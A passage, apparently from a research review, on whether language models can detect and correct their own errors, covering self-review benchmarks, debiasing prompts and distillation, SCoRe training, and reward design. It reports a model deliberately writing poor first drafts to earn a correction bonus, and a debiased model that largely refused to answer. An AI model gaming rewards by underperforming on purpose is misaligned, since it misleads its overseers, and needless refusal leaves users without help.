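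Results varied widely in the largest recent survey, *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), which tested 29 open-weight models. Asking models to review their answers lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on grade-school maths and 9 of 26 on inferring causes from correlations. Zhang also gave 11 models five versions of the review request on the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, though the neutral version lowered it least. Wording that pushed harder for a change added more errors than corrections. More specific instructions, including those borrowed from human debiasing research, may do better.

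Some large gains overstate how much review helps. In Zhang's survey, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4 to 43.0 percent on grade-school maths. An older Llama model scored 62.0 percent on the same benchmark in experiments by Huang and colleagues, although it was much larger. The newer model's low first score may therefore mean that many of its answers were cut off or badly formatted. *The Calibration Floor* found this problem in two very large models, where review appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 27.5 points. When it counted only questions where the grading software could read both answers, the net gain was zero in all five tests.

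The best evidence from stronger models comes from programming. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for 116 medium and hard competition problems. A reviewer then read each program and submitted a final version without running any code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Accuracy | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
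| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% → 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% → 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% → 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% → 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 clearly gained from reviewing its own work. It fixed significantly more programs than it broke, whereas fresh attempts under the same conditions would fix and break about the same number. A weak first prompt is unlikely to explain the gain, because the original prompt had already asked for correct code that handled unusual cases. Claude fixed three programs and broke three, as would be expected from fresh attempts, though with so few changes the experiment could have missed a small effect.

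Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already done more checking in its first pass, which took 86 seconds per problem on average, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5. Review may therefore have given GPT-5.5 computation it could have used at the start. Giving GPT-5.5 more time for its first draft would test this explanation. Even with self-review, GPT-5.5 remained less accurate than Claude's first drafts.

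Claude Opus 4.7 did improve on another task, in *AstroAlertBench* (2026), where models classified astronomical events and then reviewed their own answers. Its accuracy rose to 80 percent both with and without extended reasoning, and it changed no correct answers to wrong ones. The reported significance levels imply that it corrected only 10 answers in one mode and 15 in the other, so the test was small. GPT-5.4's gain was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, changed none of its classifications but rated its own work more highly the second time.

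### Finding an error and fixing it

A model reviewing its answer can fail because it doesn't notice an error or because it can't produce a better answer. Tyen and colleagues separated these two causes in 2024. According to *The Calibration Floor*, they found that models could correct mistakes when told where the mistakes were, which suggests that the main obstacle was finding them.

Models can miss their own errors when they review answers to medical questions. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) let GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini review their answers up to ten times, stopping once the model accepted an answer. Accuracy barely changed. GPT-4o went from 87.8 to 88.8 percent on licensing-exam questions and from 70.8 to 69.0 percent on questions about research abstracts. But it accepted its first answer more than 85 percent of the time,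 so it rarely used the extra rounds. On the research questions, 29 percent of its first answers were wrong, so it must have approved at least about half of those errors at the first review.

Tao and colleagues told models whether each answer was right or wrong, so the models did not have to find their own errors. On the explanation-matching task, a model that ruled out its wrong answer and guessed among the other three would be right 33.3 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3 percent of its errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2 percent, and GPT-4o 33.4 percent, which is about chance. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only about 17 percent. They did worse than guessing even after being told which answers were wrong, so finding errors was not their only problem. All five models were more accurate than after ordinary review, partly because they kept nearly every answer they were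 told was right.

A model can also repair an answer without recognising that it was wrong. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three older models to judge their own wrong solutions to maths problems and, separately, to correct them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10 percent of its errors but repaired 29 percent, presumably because it solved some problems afresh. GPT-3.5 recognised 82 percent of its errors but repaired only 27 percent. Li did not test correct solutions, so GPT-3.5 may call most solutions wrong, whether or not they are. Two of the models did worse when told where their error was, but those locations came from the models themselves and may have been mistaken, so this result does not contradict Tyen and colleagues.

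Models sometimes fail to correct errors in their own text that they can correct elsewhere. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output. Models were much less likely to correct the errors in their own output, with a gap of 64.5 percent on this benchmark. Because the errors were identical, lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap. Training on examples of correction reduced the gap considerably.

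After noticing a failure, a model has to explain it before fixing it, and that explanation can be wrong too. Zhou gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 questions that required combining facts from several passages. When an answer was marked wrong, the model was told so and had to choose one of five causes, such as reading the wrong passage, faulty reasoning or bad formatting. It chose formatting in 96 of its 100 first diagnoses, and on 58 questions it repeated that diagnosis until it ran out of attempts. Some of these diagnoses may have been right, because strict grading could reject a correct answer over its wording. But on one question the model corrected its formatting twice before it recognised that it had been looking in the wrong passage, and then it found the answer.

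## Human debiasing methods given to models by prompt and by fine-tuning

A generic request to review an answer gives a model no method for doing so. Two of the instructions that helped people with Wason's number task are more specific. In Dual-Goal, the player looks for two rules at once, and in Think-in-Opposites, the player reverses one property of the last example. Jhaveri and colleagues gave both instructions to language models, then trained models to behave as if they had received Think-in-Opposites. This is the most direct test so far of whether a method for reducing confirmation bias in people also works on models.

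### The number game with models as players

Each game starts with three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 12, −36, −36 for "all numbers are even". The model guesses the rule, proposes three numbers as a test, and learns whether they fit. It repeats this for 45 rounds, and nobody tells it whether a guess is right. The starting numbers always fit at least four plausible rules, so the first guess is usually wrong. The test set has 80 games with 16 different hidden rules.

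In one illustration, a model without special instructions guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. It tests 2-4-4 and 4-6-6, gets a yes both times and keeps its guess. Under Dual-Goal, the model must also describe the numbers that break the rule, and it tests 2-4-6. This also fits the hidden rule, so the second and third numbers don't have to be equal, and the model changes its guess to "all even".

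The researchers also calculated Wason's ratio of tests that contradict the guess to tests that fit it, which they call the incompatible-to-compatible ratio. They classified each test by having another model turn the guess into a short program and then running the program on the three numbers.

Results are reported for eleven models, but three of these are Qwen3 models that played a second time in thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before each move. The best-known result, a rise in success from 42 to 56 percent, matches the average for the six models in thinking mode. The five models not in thinking mode solved 19 percent of games with no instruction, 25 percent with Think-in-Opposites and only 13 percent with Dual-Goal. Across all eleven, the average rose from 32 to 39 percent.

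A game counts as solved if the model names the rule at any point. The share of games that the model solved after a wrong first guess is a kind of repair rate. The table shows this rate for the models in thinking mode, with the incompatible-to-compatible ratio in brackets.

| Model | No instruction | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) | 35% (0.55) |
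| Qwen3-14B | 24% (0.19) | 40% (0.26) | 51% (0.40) |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% (0.14) | 56% (0.54) | 54% (0.77) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 30% (0.32) | 40% (0.48) | 46% (0.61) |
| QwQ-32B | 44% (0.36) | 55% (0.37) | 53% (0.81) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% (0.66) | 76% (0.75) | 75% (0.77) |

Both instructions raised the repair rate in every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, gained the least. It solved 58 games without an instruction and 62 with either instruction. Today's models are stronger and may have even less to gain on this game.

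The researchers report no break rate, which is how often models abandoned a right guess, though they could have measured it because every game ran for the full 45 rounds. A model that named the right rule in round 10 and dropped it in round 11 was still counted as solving the game. Guesses also vary by chance. When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B for its guess again from the same point in a game, about 18 percent of the new guesses disagreed with the original. A model that keeps changing its guess has more chances to name the right rule, whether or not it has learned anything from its tests.

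### What the instructions change

Across models and instructions, a higher ratio of tests that could prove the model wrong went with more success, which could explain the gains. But several signs suggest that this ratio is a poor measure of useful doubt.

Switching on thinking mode raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33 to 41 percent, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. Without thinking mode, these models wrote only about seven or eight tokens per move, so they may often have accidentally proposed numbers that broke their own rule. The ratio counts these accidents as contradicting tests.

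Another comes from an easier version of the game, in which the researchers listed the possible rules, told the models that all were equally likely and allowed only four tests. Think-in-Opposites doubled the ratio in the two larger Qwen3 models, but it raised one model's success rate by only two percentage points and did not raise the other's. Only the smallest model improved much, from 69 to 78 percent. Jhaveri and colleagues think the game had become too simple for exploration to matter.

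The list may also have removed the hardest step, thinking of the right alternative. With no special instruction, the three models solved 69 to 79 percent of games with the list and 21 to 41 percent of the original games without it. This comparison is rough, because a list makes lucky guesses easier. If the list held 12 rules, a model that named any five would succeed 42 percent of the time. But the difference agrees with the results of Gogleva and colleagues, whose models did far better when told what each possible cause predicted.

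The instructions also helped with different kinds of rules. On rules about sign, such as "all positive", Dual-Goal raised average success in thinking mode from 14 to 72 percent, while Think-in-Opposites raised it only to 26 percent. Perhaps describing the numbers that break a rule leads a model to consider negative ones. On rules about properties such as being prime, Dual-Goal lowered average success from 65 to 57 percent, while Think-in-Opposites raised it to 71 percent. Much of Dual-Goal's benefit may therefore come from getting the model to consider one possibility it would otherwise neglect.

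Extra reasoning could explain only some of the improvement. The instructions made Qwen3-8B write 58 to 97 percent more per move, but Qwen3-14B wrote hardly more under Dual-Goal than before, and its success still rose from 34 to 58 percent.

Models seem to need some room to reason to use the instructions. Without thinking mode, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B began 146 Dual-Goal games with a wrong guess and did not find the right rule in any of them.

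### Better experiments, same hypotheses

Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, borrowed a different method from science teachers, who tell students to change one variable at a time. Beginners often change several at once and then can't tell which one mattered. The agents in the study had to discover a hidden formula with three to five variables by setting the variables and observing the result.

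The researchers advised agents to change one variable at a time, prompted them to describe how each change affected the result, and made them state a hypothesis at set points. The share of the agents' experiments that followed the one-variable rule was 92 percent with guidance, compared with 22 percent without guidance or worked examples.

Success improved much less. The table shows the share of 174 formulas that three of the seven models discovered without worked examples. In the guided version, the agent also learned whether each hypothesis was right, so the middle column shows the effect of that information alone.

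| Model | No guidance | Told whether hypotheses are right | Full guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.6% | 13.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.3% | 8.6% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 19.5% | 19.5% |

For the Llama and Qwen models, most of the gain came from the guidance itself. GPT-4o did just as well without the guidance, when it received only the verdicts on its hypotheses. Even when nearly every experiment was properly designed, the best of these models missed three-quarters of the formulas. These models are older and answer without a separate reasoning stage.

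Better evidence did not reliably stop the models from repeating old hypotheses either. Without worked examples, guidance halved Qwen2.5-32B's repetition rate, from 0.44 to 0.22. With three examples in the prompt, all three models that Knežević and colleagues examined closely repeated hypotheses more often with guidance than without it. The samples were small, so the increase may be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that a model will drop a bad hypothesis once it runs good experiments.

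### Advice that backfires

Instructions against bias can also make answers worse. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B on four families of bias. Instructions greatly reduced the models' tendency to choose the first option listed. But on judgment biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number or by money already spent, they lowered accuracy by 4.4 percent. A model can ignore the order of a list without knowing anything about the options, but to make a better judgment it has to work out what the evidence supports. The benchmark does not cover confirmation bias, so it is uncertain how far this pattern extends to first explanations.

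The researchers also looked for these biases inside the two open models. Their first probes distinguished biased from unbiased conditions with more than 99 percent accuracy, but only because one set of prompts contained a debiasing instruction and the other did not. They then gave both sets instructions of the same form, one encouraging the mental shortcut and the other warning against it. The probes were still 97.8 percent accurate, but even these may have been detecting the difference in wording.

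Altering activations along the identified directions reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 percent. Random directions worked almost as well, with a difference of only 1.6 percent, so much of the reduction may have come from disturbing the model in general. The results therefore don't show that the identified directions control open-mindedness. The intervention for judgment biases also lowered Qwen's score on tests of other abilities by 19 points.

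### Moving the instruction into the weights

To keep the effect without the prompt, Jhaveri and colleagues used context distillation. They chose Think-in-Opposites because Dual-Goal changes the format of the answers. In the simplest version, a model learns from its own prompted behaviour:

1. The model plays 1,600 training games with the Think-in-Opposites instruction. None of the rules in these games appears in the test games.
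2. The researchers collect every turn in which it proposed a test, including its reasoning. With 45 tests per game, this gives 72,000 examples.
3. They replace the Think-in-Opposites instruction at the start of each example with the ordinary one, and leave the rest of the game's history as it was.
4. They train the model to produce the same reasoning and the same test after this altered input.

Let h be the history of a game under the ordinary instruction, and y₁ to y_T the tokens that the model wrote under Think-in-Opposites. Training minimises the average over all examples of

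loss = −[log p(y₁ | h) + log p(y₂ | h, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | h, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)].

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but only on the turns in which the model proposes a test, so the model gets no direct practice at guessing rules. The examples include games the model never solved. The training is therefore meant to teach a way of investigating rather than particular answers.

The researchers also trained the 8B model on the outputs of the larger 32B model, with and without the special instruction. The table shows the results on the test games. All models played with the ordinary instruction, except those in the rows marked "prompted".

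| Version | Success | Incompatible-to-compatible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted with Think-in-Opposites | 36% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own prompted outputs | 35% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the 32B model's ordinary outputs | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the 32B model's prompted outputs | 59% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 41% | 0.14 |
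| Qwen3-32B, prompted with Think-in-Opposites | 61% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on its own prompted outputs | 64% | 0.33 |

Both models did about as well after training on their own outputs as they had with the prompt. The gain was clearly significant for the larger model and just short of significance for the smaller one (p = 0.053). The models were tested on new rules, so they had learned more than a list of answers, which is good evidence of near transfer.

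The 8B model improved more from imitating a more capable model than from imitating its own prompted behaviour, even though the more capable model had received no advice about opposites. Combining the two worked best. Skill in choosing and interpreting tests therefore seems to matter at least as much as willingness to look for contradictions.

The researchers did not train either model on its own outputs generated without the special instruction. That control would show how much of the gain came from thinking in opposites and how much from practice with the game's format.

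### A machine with hidden causes

To test whether the models could apply what they had learned to another task, Jhaveri and colleagues used the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists designed to study causal reasoning in children. A machine turns on when the right objects are placed on it. The player has to find out which objects matter, and whether the machine needs all of them, at least one or exactly one. The models played 192 games with four or eight objects, again alternating between guesses and tests.

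| Model | Original | Trained on the number game | Prompted with Think-in-Opposites | Trained and prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 34% | 40% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 77% | 86% | 85% |

Much of what the 32B model learned in training transferred to the new task. The 8B model's two-point gain could easily be chance. Prompting worked better than training for both models, and with the prompt, the trained models did no better than the original ones.

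The 32B model did transfer what it learned to new material, but the Blicket test has the same structure as the number game. In both, the model guesses, tests, and guesses again, and it gets a clear answer after every test. A model investigating a software fault isn't given this sequence of steps and often gets no clear answer.

### Mathematics after a wrong answer

The more distant test used two sets of hard mathematics problems, AIME 2025 and Beyond AIME, to compare the original Qwen3 models with the versions trained on their own number-game outputs. A model that gave a wrong answer was told so and asked to review its working, fix the mistake and try again, with up to five further attempts per problem.

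| Model | AIME 2025: original → trained | Beyond AIME: original → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33% → 60% | 30% → 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73% → 80% | 52% → 54% |

Both gains for the 8B model were statistically significant, but neither gain for the 32B model was. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the reported p-value of 0.0386 implies that the trained 8B model solved ten that the original did not and missed two that the original solved. A net gain of eight problems from training on a number game is striking, but it is limited evidence for a general claim.

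The researchers decided which answers to doubt, so this experiment does not test whether a model will doubt its own answer. The models never had to reconsider a right answer, so the experiment also cannot show whether doubt would make them abandon one. The break rate was zero by design, as it was when Reflexion used correct answers to decide when to stop. Training that only made the model more inclined to try something different would have scored just as well. The percentages also include problems that the models solved at the first attempt, so they are not repair rates.

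The researchers checked whether training had damaged ordinary mathematical ability. On grade-school problems with a single attempt, the 8B model's accuracy fell from 91.9 to 89.9 percent, while the 32B model's was essentially unchanged. These results are reassuring about general skill, but they don't show whether the trained models would abandon right answers when asked to reconsider.

The two models also improved significantly on different tasks, the smaller in mathematics and the larger on the Blicket test. The larger model had less room to improve in mathematics. But the smaller model failed two thirds of the Blicket games, so lack of room cannot explain why training helped it so little there. If training had given both models the same general habit, the results should have been more consistent. Jhaveri and colleagues tested the models without training them further on anything else, so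 their results don't show whether the gains would survive further training.

### Practices against prejudice

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, applied another human programme to models, one that psychologists developed to help people break habits of prejudice. It has five practices:

- replace a stereotype with a fairer account;
- imagine someone who contradicts it;
- look for facts about the individual;
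- take that person's perspective;
- recall a good experience with a member of the group.

The last of these is strange for a model, because a model has no colleagues to remember. The training examples for this method contain invented memories, such as one of a successful project under a non-binary manager.

The researchers turned each practice into three steps and gave the steps to models in three ways. The first was to put the steps in the prompt, with or without a worked example. The second was to fine-tune the model on 500 examples of biased statements and corrected responses, mixed with 100 ordinary examples. The third was to have the model answer a question and then revise its answer by following the steps, with a warning that the question might trigger bias.

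One of their tests, CrowS-Pairs, uses pairs of sentences in which one fits a stereotype more than the other. An unbiased model should prefer the more stereotyped sentence half the time. The table shows how many percentage points closer to 50% each method brought a model when the prompt contained no worked example.

| Model | Fine-tuning alone | Guided revision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 11.8 | 15.0 |
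| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.6 | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.1 | 15.0 | 12.5 |

Guided revision produced most of the improvement on this test and on several others. Fine-tuning alone detectably improved two of six measures in the smallest model and none in the larger two. When combined with revision, it helped the smallest model but gave the larger two no consistent benefit.

This is less encouraging for training than the results on the number game, perhaps partly because Raj and colleagues used 500 relevant examples, while Jhaveri and colleagues used 72,000. Raj and colleagues' examples also look quite different from the tests. They show how to respond to an openly biased statement, while the tests mostly ask a model to choose between options.

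All five practices worked about equally well, including the one based on invented memories. Raj and colleagues credit the psychological framing that the five share. A simpler possibility is that the warning about bias and the second pass produced most of the effect, whatever the steps between them. A test that kept the warning and the second pass but left out the five practices would help to separate these explanations.

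Some of the low bias scores also came from overcorrection. With a worked example in its prompt, Llama 3.1 8B went from preferring the stereotyped sentence 65 percent of the time to preferring it 21 percent of the time, which is further from the ideal in the opposite direction. In a small test of open-ended writing, fine-tuning with guided revision reduced harmful content from 0.96 to 0.10 or less on a six-point scale. But the model had also mostly stopped answering, with its score for refusing or deflecting on the same outputs rising from 0.10 to at least 1.90 out of 2.

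Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their methods changed how models process social information or only produced text that scores well. They also studied social bias rather than first explanations. In one test question, a man and a woman were late for a meeting, and the model must say which was the secretary. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model can learn to give that answer whenever a question invites a stereotype. No similar rule works for diagnoses, because the first diagnosis is often right. The study is better evidence about how to deliver a method to a model than about whether the model will then revise its explanations well.

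### Training and reminders

Kahneman doubted that debiasing training would help people much without reminders, but trained students did better on the racing case without them. Results from models so far fit his view fairly well, although training fully replaced the reminder on the number game. On the Blicket test, training gave the 32B model about two thirds of the benefit of a prompt, and gave the 8B model little of it. In the work on prejudice, an instruction during revision helped far more than fine-tuning.

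Even the trained models had cues to question their answers. In the Blicket evaluation, the model is asked for a new test after every guess, and in the mathematics evaluation, it is told that it is wrong. Neither study includes a task like the racing case, where nothing suggests that a hypothesis needs testing.

Reminding a model is easier than reminding a person, because a developer can attach the same instruction to every conversation. But Raj and colleagues measured that guided revision doubles the time each answer takes. Someone also has to choose the right reminder for the task. Jhaveri and colleagues rewrote Think-in-Opposites for the Blicket test to refer to objects and hypotheses instead of triples of numbers. They could not adapt Dual-Goal, because a guess about which objects matter and how they combine has no clear opposite.

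## Training models to correct themselves

Jhaveri and colleagues used fine-tuning to teach models a way to test their guesses. Developers can also train correction directly, by having a model answer a question, look at its answer and then answer again. The most obvious method, training the model to imitate examples in which a wrong answer becomes a right one, works poorly. Later methods mostly try to avoid the problems that cause this.

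### Imitating corrections

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tested imitation on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with competition maths problems. After the model answered a problem, they told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error. They used the same message whether the solution was right or wrong.

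The researchers built training examples in two ways. One method, STaR, kept the model's own transcripts in which the second answer fixed the first. The other paired a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem, as if the model had written one after the other. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. The table shows results on 500 test problems, with repair and break rates calculated from the published shares. The last row shows SCoRe, the researchers' own reinforcement learning method.

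| Training | Accuracy, first → second answer | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% → 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% → 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR, plus right answers kept | 53.6% → 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Paired answers | 52.4% → 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Paired answers, plus right answers kept | 55.0% → 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% → 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Every STaR example shows a successful change, so the data doesn't teach the model when to leave an answer alone. After examples of right answers that stay right were added, the model spoiled fewer right answers but also fixed fewer wrong ones. Adding such examples to the paired answers stopped the model from fixing any. Kumar and colleagues call this behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then repeat it with few or no edits.

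The other problem is that the examples contain the original model's mistakes, while the model's first answers change during training. As training on paired answers continued, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own current ones.

The same thing happened in programming, where the researchers used Gemini 1.0 Pro. Training on paired answers raised the model's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3 to 59.8 percent, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6. But when it reviewed its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1 to 54.3 percent.

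### SCoRe's two stages

Reinforcement learning lets a model practise on the mistakes it currently makes, but doesn't prevent behaviour collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct second answers, its first and second answers improved together, and it soon stopped changing its answer. On the training problems, it could earn the full reward by getting the answer right the first time and repeating it.

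SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a right second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can't do much to improve its first answer, so it has to learn to improve the second. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second answer scores

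r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), with α = 10.

Fixing an error scores 11, keeping a right answer scores 1, leaving an error scores 0, and spoiling a right answer scores −10.

In one test problem, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first multiplied the numbers to get 192 and gave the remainder as 1. On review, it replaced the 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. This reduced the product to 24, and the model found the right answer, 3.

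Most of SCoRe's benefit came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. On the 500 problems, the untrained model corrected 23 wrong answers and changed 79 right answers to wrong ones, while the trained model corrected 29 and spoiled 7. The share of wrong answers corrected rose from 9.7 to 14.5 percent, a difference small enough to be chance, although the errors that remained after training may also have been harder to fix.

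Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points, the difference between the trained model's 4.4-point gain after review and the untrained model's 11.2-point loss. Much of the untrained model's loss probably comes from a review message that hints at an error, since it lost only 1.0 point under Self-Refine's prompts. A more informative comparison is with a model that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning to answer just once. That model scored 61.8 percent, and SCoRe's reviewed answers were right on 13 more problems out of 500.

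Revising solutions was also a better use of computation than generating more of them. A majority vote among 32 separate solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while 16 solutions, each revised once, raised it by 10.5.

Later methods divide the task further. *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to verify their answers and to correct them. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) first trains a model to prefer correct reasoning steps, then to flag a wrong step and write a replacement. The argument for this order is that a model that reasons poorly will make mistakes when it judges a step and again when it rewrites it, and these mistakes compound.

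*Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports that argument. Reinforcement learning did not teach models that reasoned poorly in Korean to correct wrong maths solutions in that language. Training on several attempts per problem does not always help either. In *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025), models trained this way had no clear advantage when they could try repeatedly, and did worse when each attempt started afresh.

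### Rechecking as a by-product

The Chinese company DeepSeek got a model to recheck its work without rewarding self-correction. In 2025 it described R1-Zero, an experimental version of its R1 model. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which has learned only to predict text. It scored the replies with a simple rule and gave the model no examples of rechecking. According to *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025), the model still began to reflect on its work and correct itself in a human-sounding tone, with phrases such as "Wait, wait". DeepSeek called this an "aha moment".

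Suppose a model writes eight replies to a problem, each scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and two are right. The average score is 0.25, so each right reply is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training gives every token in a right reply the same credit and makes it more likely, whether it is a "wait" that came just before the model caught an error or a "wait" that served no purpose. If rechecking is more common in right replies than in wrong ones, the model will do it more often.

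This process can only reinforce something the model already writes occasionally, so researchers have debated whether training created the rechecking or amplified it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, on 500 maths problems. The base model already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and sometimes set out to verify its work. R1-Zero did so more often, but its reflection did not necessarily make it more accurate. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) also concludes that self-reflection develops during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text.

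*SRPO* (2025) reports that its model did little checking early in reinforcement learning but clearly reflected and backtracked later. It concludes that the model developed the ability to verify its own work. *Logic-RL* (2025) found reflection by the tenth training step, followed by steady growth without a sudden jump. One would also expect both results if training amplified a rare habit the model already had.

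*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traced the word "wait" through different stages of one base model's training, and through reinforcement learning on several base models, some of which already used it. It favours the view that models inherit the word from their base models, and treats a reported case of "wait a moment" emerging during reinforcement learning as isolated.

The evidence therefore favours the view that training makes an existing habit more common, at least for the wording. That could still be valuable if the habit repairs errors, but more frequent reflective phrases are poor evidence that it does. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) compared models that answer questions about images. "Aha" expressions were about twice as frequent in MM-Eureka, a model trained with reinforcement learning, as in Qwen2.5-VL. Replies containing them were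 right 18.7 percent of the time in MM-Eureka and 20.2 percent in Qwen2.5-VL. Models may write such phrases mostly on hard questions, so these figures don't show that reflection is useless.

Successful self-corrections can be so rare that training has almost none to reinforce. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports that under standard reinforcement learning, at most 0.3 percent of samples went from a wrong answer to a right one, even when the researchers inserted a "Wait" themselves.

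### What a right first answer is worth

Rewarding the final answer also affects how much a model gains from being right the first time. Lin and colleagues derive this from the accuracy formula. A right first answer survives review with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the break rate. A wrong first answer still ends up right with probability ρ, the repair rate. The expected advantage of being right at first is therefore

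(1 − δ) − ρ = 1 − ρ − δ.

As review improves, a wrong first answer costs the model less, so training puts less pressure on it to get the first answer right.

Rewarding improvement, r₂ − r₁, reverses the incentive by giving the model a higher average reward when its first answer is wrong. A right first answer can only stay right or become wrong, so its expected reward is −δ, where δ is the probability that the model changes a right answer to a wrong one. A wrong first answer has an expected reward of ρ, the probability that the model corrects it.

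The table compares a weak reviewer (ρ = 0.3, δ = 0.1) with a strong one (ρ = 0.6, δ = 0.05). Each cell lists the expected reward after a right first answer, followed by the expected reward after a wrong one.

| Reward | Weak reviewer | Strong reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 0.90 / 0.30 | 0.95 / 0.60 |
| Improvement only | −0.10 / 0.30 | −0.05 / 0.60 |
| Final answer, plus 1 for a repair | 0.90 / 0.60 | 0.95 / 1.20 |

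With a final-answer reward, the advantage of starting right falls from 0.60 for the weak reviewer to 0.35 for the strong one, but the incentive still favours a correct first answer. With a bonus for repairs, the incentive can reverse during training. In the last row, the weak reviewer does better by starting right, but the strong reviewer does better by starting wrong. A bonus of size c favours a wrong start once c exceeds (1 − ρ − δ)/ρ, which is 2 for the weak reviewer and about 0.58 for the strong one. A bonus that looks safe at the start of training may therefore become harmful as the model improves.

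*MM-ReCoder* (2026) reports such a case in a model that writes code to reproduce charts. A self-correction bonus of just 0.1 led the model to write extremely poor first versions on purpose. SCoRe's bonus is far larger, but SCoRe credits the first answer only with its own score, so repairing an error later does not reward the model for having made it.

Lin and colleagues tested their argument on a model that answers multiple-choice questions about videos. The model sees a coarse preview and up to eight sharper frames, gives an answer, and can then keep it, look again or search for more frames. In one case, it saw two mugshots and answered wrongly, then found a third mugshot later in the video and corrected itself. Unlike models trained with SCoRe, this model can get new evidence during review.

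Their remedy, CoFiRE, has three main parts:

- **Separate credit.** The first answer earns a reward only for being right itself, and this reward counts for more if first-answer accuracy falls too low. Review earns 1 for a repair, loses 1.5 for a break and loses 0.2 for swapping one wrong answer for another.
- **Anchoring.** Where the original model's answer was right, extra training keeps the new model close to it.
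- **Protection.** When an update that improves review would make first answers worse, the method removes the conflicting part of the update.

The table shows accuracy before and after review. The standard method rewards the right final answer and adds a bonus for repairs.

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Standard method | CoFiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 60.4% → 60.1% | 60.3% → 60.8% | 64.2% → 64.5% |
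| MLVU | 65.9% → 65.5% | 65.9% → 67.8% | 69.9% → 71.2% |
| LongVideoBench | 58.3% → 57.6% | 57.9% → 61.2% | 62.3% → 65.2% |

As the derivation suggests, the standard method improved review but not first answers. Lin and colleagues call the effect "confidence erosion", but first answers mostly stagnated, and the largest drop was 0.4 points. The incentive also seems to explain only part of the problem. On Video-MME, separate credit alone raised first-answer accuracy by 0.7 points, out of a total gain of 3.9. Each version was trained only once, so the 0.7-point difference could be due to chance.

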